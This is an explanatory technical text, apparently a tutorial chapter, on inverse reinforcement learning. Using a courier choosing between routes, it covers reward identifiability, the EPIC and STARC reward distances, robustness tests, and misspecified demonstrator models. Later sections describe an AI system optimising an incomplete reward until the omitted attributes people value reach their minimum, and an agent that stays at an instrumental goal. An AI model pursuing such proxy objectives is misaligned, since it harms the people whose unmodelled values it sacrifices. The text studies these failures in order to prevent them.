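Full rank means that enough data could determine the weights, but the user can't infer from it how much data that takes. A conjunction can include, negate or leave out each of 31 independent yes-or-no components, so there are 3³¹ possible conjunctions, or about 600 trillion. Identifying one of them takes about 49 bits of information. A choice between two routes provides at most 0.28 bits if the courier takes the better one 80% of the time, so the learner would need at least 177 trips, even if every trip were as informative as possible. Doubling the number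 of components would double this minimum. Ordinary trips are much less informative, since many repeat the same choice.

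## Testing a recovered reward before it is used

Fitted weights are easy to read but a poor way to compare fits. Suppose the courier's true weights are 0.386 on speed and 1 on smoothness. If the features are instead speed and "speed plus smoothness", the same reward has weights of −0.614 and 1, and a reader might conclude that the courier dislikes speed. Converting the weights back requires an invertible matrix between the two feature lists, so it is impossible when one list lacks a feature or one of the rewards is a neural network.

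Comparing the rewards state by state is not enough either. Doubling a reward changes its values but not how it ranks policies. Conversely, a reward whose values are all near zero is numerically close to its negative, although the two rank policies in opposite orders.

### Distances between rewards

The usual test is to train an agent on the learned reward and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this can mislead, because the agent may fail with the right reward if training goes badly, or succeed with a wrong one. Suppose a user ranks three destinations and the learned reward swaps the second and third. The agent goes to the right place until the first destination closes, and then goes to the user's third choice instead of the second.

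Their alternative, EPIC, compares two rewards without training an agent. It first removes potential shaping by replacing each reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently from fixed distributions. If shaping raises the potential of state s, it lowers the first term and raises the term −R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

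√((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Correlation ignores scale and added constants, so the units of the features make no difference.

The courier makes a single choice, so the first step adds the same constant to every route, and only the correlation matters. The table compares the true reward with the reward recovered by a learner whose only feature is speed. As before, the speed and smoothness scores are (1, 1) for A, (0, 0) for B, (1, 0) for C and (0, 1) for D.

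| Routes in the comparison | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 |
| All four, with 90% of the weight on A and B | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| All four equally | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| C and D | −1 | 1 |

The same two rewards can look identical or opposite depending on which routes are used to compare them. The recovered reward looks most accurate on the demonstrated routes, because the learner fit its weights to those routes.

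Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the loss from optimising the wrong reward, even in a new environment, provided the coverage distribution includes the transitions that the optimal policies use. The bound is proportional to a constant K, which measures how much more often a transition occurs under those policies than under the coverage distribution. With four equally likely routes, K is 4 and the bound allows a loss of more than 30, although the best and worst routes differ by only 1.386. The theorem is therefore more useful as a reason to choose a broad coverage distribution than as an estimate of the loss.

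Broad coverage also has a drawback. Because EPIC draws states independently, it may evaluate rewards on a jump from one side of the city to the other. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward is often inaccurate on transitions so unlike its training data. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of computing distances from few sampled transitions.

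STARC distances, introduced in *STARC* (2023), use the environment's actual transition probabilities. They have three steps.

1. Remove potential shaping, along with any differences in how a reward divides the same expected amount among the possible next states. One way is to choose any policy π, calculate its value function V under R, and replace R(s, a, s′) with E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].
2. Divide the result by its length, unless it is zero.
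3. Measure the distance between the two results. Half the Euclidean distance gives a scale from 0 to 1.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that a STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, measured as a share of the range between the best and worst policies. Gleave and colleagues had shown that no distance can give a lower bound in every environment, because all policies are equally good where actions have no effect. The two results are compatible because a STARC distance is specific to one environment and discount factor.

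When all four routes are available, the standard STARC distance is also 0.57. The speed learner is indifferent between A and C, and choosing C loses one unit of smoothness, or 72% of the range. If the environment contains only A and B, the distance falls to zero.

Outside experiments, the true reward is unknown. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with one another, reasoning that a result reached by several methods is more likely to be right. This argument is weak when all the methods use the same feature list, because they can all be missing the same features. Refitting the reward with altered features is a more demanding test.

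### Refitting with altered features

Before changing any features, the user should refit the reward several times on resampled demonstrations with different random seeds. The variation between these fits shows how large a later difference in the reward must be to distinguish it from noise. The user then refits after each change to the features.

1. Multiply one feature by 10.
2. Replace the features with a random invertible mixture of them.
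3. Add errors as large as those the real sensors might make. Neu and Szepesvári's noise of up to half a feature's maximum is a severe version.
4. Drop each feature in turn.
5. Add random numbers as extra features.

The example below uses two logs from the courier with weights of 0.386 and 1. The first contains only choices between A and B, and the second also contains an equal number of choices between C and D. Each fit starts from zero weights and maximises the likelihood, with no penalty and unlimited trips. The errors in the third change randomly raise or lower the recorded difference in smoothness by 0.5.

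| Change | First log: C over D | Second log: A over B | Second log: C over D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% | 35% |
| Smoothness multiplied by 10 | 20% | 80% | 35% |
| Speed, and speed plus smoothness | 57% | 80% | 35% |
| Errors in smoothness | 80% | 77% | 39% |
| Smoothness dropped | 80% | 58% | 58% |
| Speed dropped | 20% | 72% | 28% |
| Random number added | 50% | 80% | 35% |

Every fit to the first log predicts 80% for A over B, but the predictions for C over D range from 20% to 80%. With the second log, rescaling and mixing have no effect, and moderate errors in smoothness cause only moderate changes.

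In the first log, speed and smoothness originally differ by the same amount on every trip. Measurement noise makes recorded smoothness vary from day to day, but the courier's choices do not vary with it. The best fit therefore gives smoothness a weight of zero and speed the full 1.386. When two features always move together, the fit can give all the weight to the one measured more accurately.

The user should compare the refits by action disagreement, the share of the expert's time spent in states where two fitted policies choose different actions. This measure can miss a single serious mistake, so the user should also compare return, the total reward each policy earns. Outside a simulator with a known true reward, the user needs a proxy for return, such as people's ratings of the resulting trips. The proxy should not come from the feature list used to fit the rewards.

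The third comparison changes the environment by closing route A. Among the fits to the first log that keep both features, the unchanged one leaves C and D tied, rescaling leads to D, and mixing or noise leads to C. The courier would lose 0.614 by taking C instead of D. All the fits to the second log that keep both features lead to D.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling or mixing changes only predictions for new choices | The data leave some weights undetermined | Collect choices that separate the features |
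| Rescaling or mixing also changes the fit to the demonstrations | A penalty, a limit on the weights or early stopping | Fix the scale, or use a penalty that ignores it |
| Small errors in a feature cause a large change | Two features nearly always move together | Collect choices that separate them |
| Dropping a feature changes only new predictions | Other features stand in for it in the data | Keep it until new choices show whether it matters |
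| Dropping a feature worsens the fit | The feature, or something correlated with it, affects behaviour | Keep it |
| Random numbers receive substantial weights | Too few demonstrations for the length of the list | Collect more, or shorten the list |
| Refits agree, but people reject the behaviour in a changed environment | A missing feature, or a wrong model of the demonstrator or environment | Test each of these separately |

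The last row matters because a learner can pass every refitting test without having the right features. If speed is its only feature, there are no others to mix it with, and multiplying speed by 10 changes none of the learner's predictions. Dropping known features at least suggests how much harm a missing feature could do. If removing any one of ten features reverses important choices, the user has little reason to assume that adding a missing eleventh would not.

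### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Refitting also cannot correct a false assumption about how the courier chooses. Suppose the features are right, but half the time the courier takes whichever route a navigation app lists first. The app always lists A above B and C above D. Overall, the courier takes A on 90% of the first kind of trip and C on 68% of the second. The Boltzmann model fits both figures exactly, with weights of 1.465 on speed and 0.732 on smoothness. These weights make speed appear twice as important as smoothness, when it is less than half as important.

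Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which errors of this kind are harmless. A behavioural model maps each reward to a policy. The learner assumes the model f, but the demonstrator follows another model, g. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward R_H for which f(R_H) equals the observed policy g(R\*), where R\* is the true reward. Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold.

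1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
2. The learner's model can produce every policy that g can.
3. Rewards that produce the same policy under f are equivalent, so the learner would succeed if its model were right.
4. The two models differ.

"Equivalent" can mean that two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

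The Boltzmann model recovers the right optimal policies if the real demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The courier with the app does not meet this condition, because he or she takes C more often than D. If the app determined the choice only 10% of the time, the courier would take C on 42% of those trips, and the learned reward would correctly favour D. To recover the full ranking of policies, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about the rationality parameter β, which just rescales the learned reward. The model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error.

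None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. The later paper shows that the resulting error can be large, with a STARC distance of 0.5 or more, however small the mistake. Its example is a slippery grid, where a move to the right ends straight ahead or on either diagonal with equal probability. One reward could give 1 for each of these outcomes. Another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each right-hand diagonal. Both give the opposite values on the left. Both rewards then average 1 for choosing "right", −1 for "left" and 0 for "up" or "down", so they produce the same behaviour. On a grid that is not slippery, the second reward makes the agent go left.

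If the agent slips only 1% of the time, the second reward must assign 199 to each right-hand diagonal to have the same effect. The theorem allows such extreme rewards, but a user might reasonably rule them out.

#### Whether a feature set restores robustness

A feature list rules out many rewards. A common example is a restriction to rewards that are linear in state features. Skalse and Abate find that such restrictions make little difference to which errors in the behavioural model are harmless. An error that is harmless over all rewards remains harmless over any smaller set, unless the assumed and true models no longer differ there. Conversely, if an error is harmless over the smaller set, some error that is harmless over all rewards is identical to it on that set, unless the assumed model was already too ambiguous over all rewards.

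Restricting the reward can rule out some of the counterexamples. If the reward depends only on the state and action, and not on where the agent lands, the slippery-grid example becomes impossible, though this doesn't guarantee robustness to wrong transition probabilities. Rewarding only a single transition avoids the problem with the discount factor, but only because discounting then no longer affects which policies are optimal.

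Another negative result depends more on the feature list. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, over all rewards, no continuous behavioural model guarantees a small reward error when the observed policy is slightly wrong. Fixing the length of the rewards does not help if every reward of that length is still allowed. A short feature list with weights of length 1 does not allow them all. If every such weight vector gives some policies more value than others, a sufficiently small policy error can cause only a small reward error under the Boltzmann model. The courier's four routes meet this condition, but routes A and B alone do not. With only A and B, weights of (0.71, −0.70) and (0.70, −0.71) predict shares of 50.2% and 49.8% for A, so a tiny error in the observed share reverses the learned preference.

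All these benefits require the true reward to lie in the restricted set, and a missing feature breaks that requirement. It can also break the second condition. No weight on speed alone can reproduce both 80% for A over B and 35% for C over D, so the reward R_H assumed in the theory does not exist. The learner returns a compromise, and the theorems do not establish how good it is. They therefore mainly concern errors in the model of the demonstrator and are not evidence that a feature list is adequate.

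Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing a particular noise model in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. For each demonstrator, the user states the most reward that the person's behaviour might lose compared with the best policy. The method keeps every reward consistent with all of these limits, so adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues construct cases in which this set converges on the right rewards while maximum entropy and ranking methods keep a constant error.

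Their theory gives every state-action pair its own reward, so missing features are not a problem. Applying the same constraints to a short feature list would be a further test. Suppose one flawless demonstrator chooses A over the slower B, and another chooses D over the faster C. A reward based on speed alone needs a positive weight to explain the first choice and a negative weight to explain the second. If the user rules out a weight of zero, no speed-only reward fits both choices. Either the demonstrators were less reliable than the user stated, or the list lacks a feature.

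### What an incomplete reward can cost

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a system optimises a reward that omits something people value. Under certain conditions, its result holds whatever weights the remaining features have, so fitting those weights better would not help.

- People prefer more of every attribute.
- More of any attribute uses up some limited resource, and the system can move resources freely between attributes.
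- The reward increases with every attribute it includes and omits at least one.
- The system pushes this reward to the highest level possible, or without limit if there is no highest level.
- For any level of true utility, the set of possible states that reach it is closed and bounded. No attribute can rise or fall forever while utility stays above that level.

Their first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. If one were not, the system could lower it further and use the resources to raise one that is included. Their second theorem is that the system will end at or below any given level of utility if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

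The last condition separates harmless omissions from disastrous ones. Let x be speed and y smoothness, with true utility x + y and a reward that includes only x. If the resource limit is x + y ≤ 0, the system can trade one unit of smoothness for one unit of speed forever without changing the true utility, so the last condition fails and the conclusion does not hold. If the limit is eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2, each further sacrifice of smoothness gains less speed, and the system falls short of the best possible utility, which is again 0.

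| Lowest possible smoothness | Final utility if x + y ≤ 0 | Final utility if eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −0.51 |
| −5 | 0 | −4.31 |
| −10 | 0 | −9.31 |

"Without limit" therefore means that the loss grows as the minimum falls. For any fixed minimum, the loss here is finite. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example, a recommender system has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If no attribute can fall below zero and the system maximises the sum of the first two, those two end at 7.07 each and the others at zero, for a utility of 14.1. This is a loss if the system started at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a utility of 16, but a large gain if it started at (1, 1, 1, 1), with a utility of 4. The loss cannot be unlimited in this example, because the limit on the squares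 keeps utility between −20 and 20.

A courier's city violates several of the theorem's conditions. It has a finite number of roads, and a planner cannot make a street faster by making it rougher. With the four routes, the loss from ignoring smoothness is at most 1. The theorem is more relevant to a system that can keep reshaping its environment, or that searches so many options that it behaves as if it could.

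Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can do better by updating the reward over time or by letting it refer to the whole state, which would allow a penalty on side effects. Suppose both attributes in the second example above start at −1 and the system must leave smoothness unchanged. It then raises speed to 0.49, and utility rises from −2 to −0.51. To do this, the system must be able to measure smoothness, but it doesn't need to know how much people value it.

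A reward function can also fail badly without omitting anything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes one that gives a little reward for an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards the real one. The real goal gives a large reward M but then makes the agent wait a very long time. Staying at the instrumental goal gives M/20 per step. If reaching the real goal and returning takes 1,000 steps, that cycle averages about M/1,000 per step, so an agent that maximises average reward never leaves the instrumental goal. Inferring rewards from behaviour risks this error because experts visit useful intermediate states almost as reliably as final ones, and a feature for such a state can easily acquire a small weight.

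### Planning with several possible rewards

A user who cannot rule out such errors can plan with many rewards instead of one. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the reward that a designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants. Its assumption, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) puts it, is that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. For a true reward with weights θ, the probability that the designer writes a given proxy is proportional to

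exp(β × the true value, under θ, of the behaviour the proxy produces in training).

Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over the true weights.

In the paper's example, a robot must reach a target quickly while staying off grass. The designer tests the reward on a map with dirt and grass but no lava, and the robot is then used on a map with lava. No training path contains lava, so the lava weight does not affect the formula above and its distribution stays the same as the prior.

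Suppose each step gives a reward of −1. A direct path takes four steps, two of them on lava, and a detour takes eight steps on dirt. The extra reward for each lava cell could be −5, 0 or 5, with equal probability.

| Extra reward per lava cell | Direct path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| 5 | 6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average crosses the lava, while one that maximises the worst case takes the detour. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), which combines rewards written separately for several environments, uses the first approach and notes that it amounts to planning with the mean reward. In the paper's tests, the more cautious second approach led the robot to avoid lava.

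The robot's caution depends on the prior. If the extra reward could be only −1, 0 or 1, the direct path would score −6 at worst and the robot would take it. The scale of an untested feature therefore affects the robot's behavior, even though the robot cannot learn that scale from the training data. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to define the worst case. The robot can calculate it separately in each state or once for a whole trajectory, or it can measure each reward against some baseline features. Calculating it separately in each state is more pessimistic, because it may combine bad outcomes that do not occur together under any single reward.

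The same reasoning applies to a reward learned from demonstrations. If no expert ever encountered lava, the demonstrations don't determine the lava weight, and a single fitted value hides that uncertainty.

Cautious planning requires some input that distinguishes lava from dirt. *Inverse Reward Design* includes harder tests in which the designer provides no lava feature, but the robot has raw observations of the terrain. The robot still avoids lava because lava looks unlike anything in training. If its only input recorded lava as dirt, every candidate reward would give the direct path −4 and the detour −8, so the robot would cross the lava with no sign of uncertainty.
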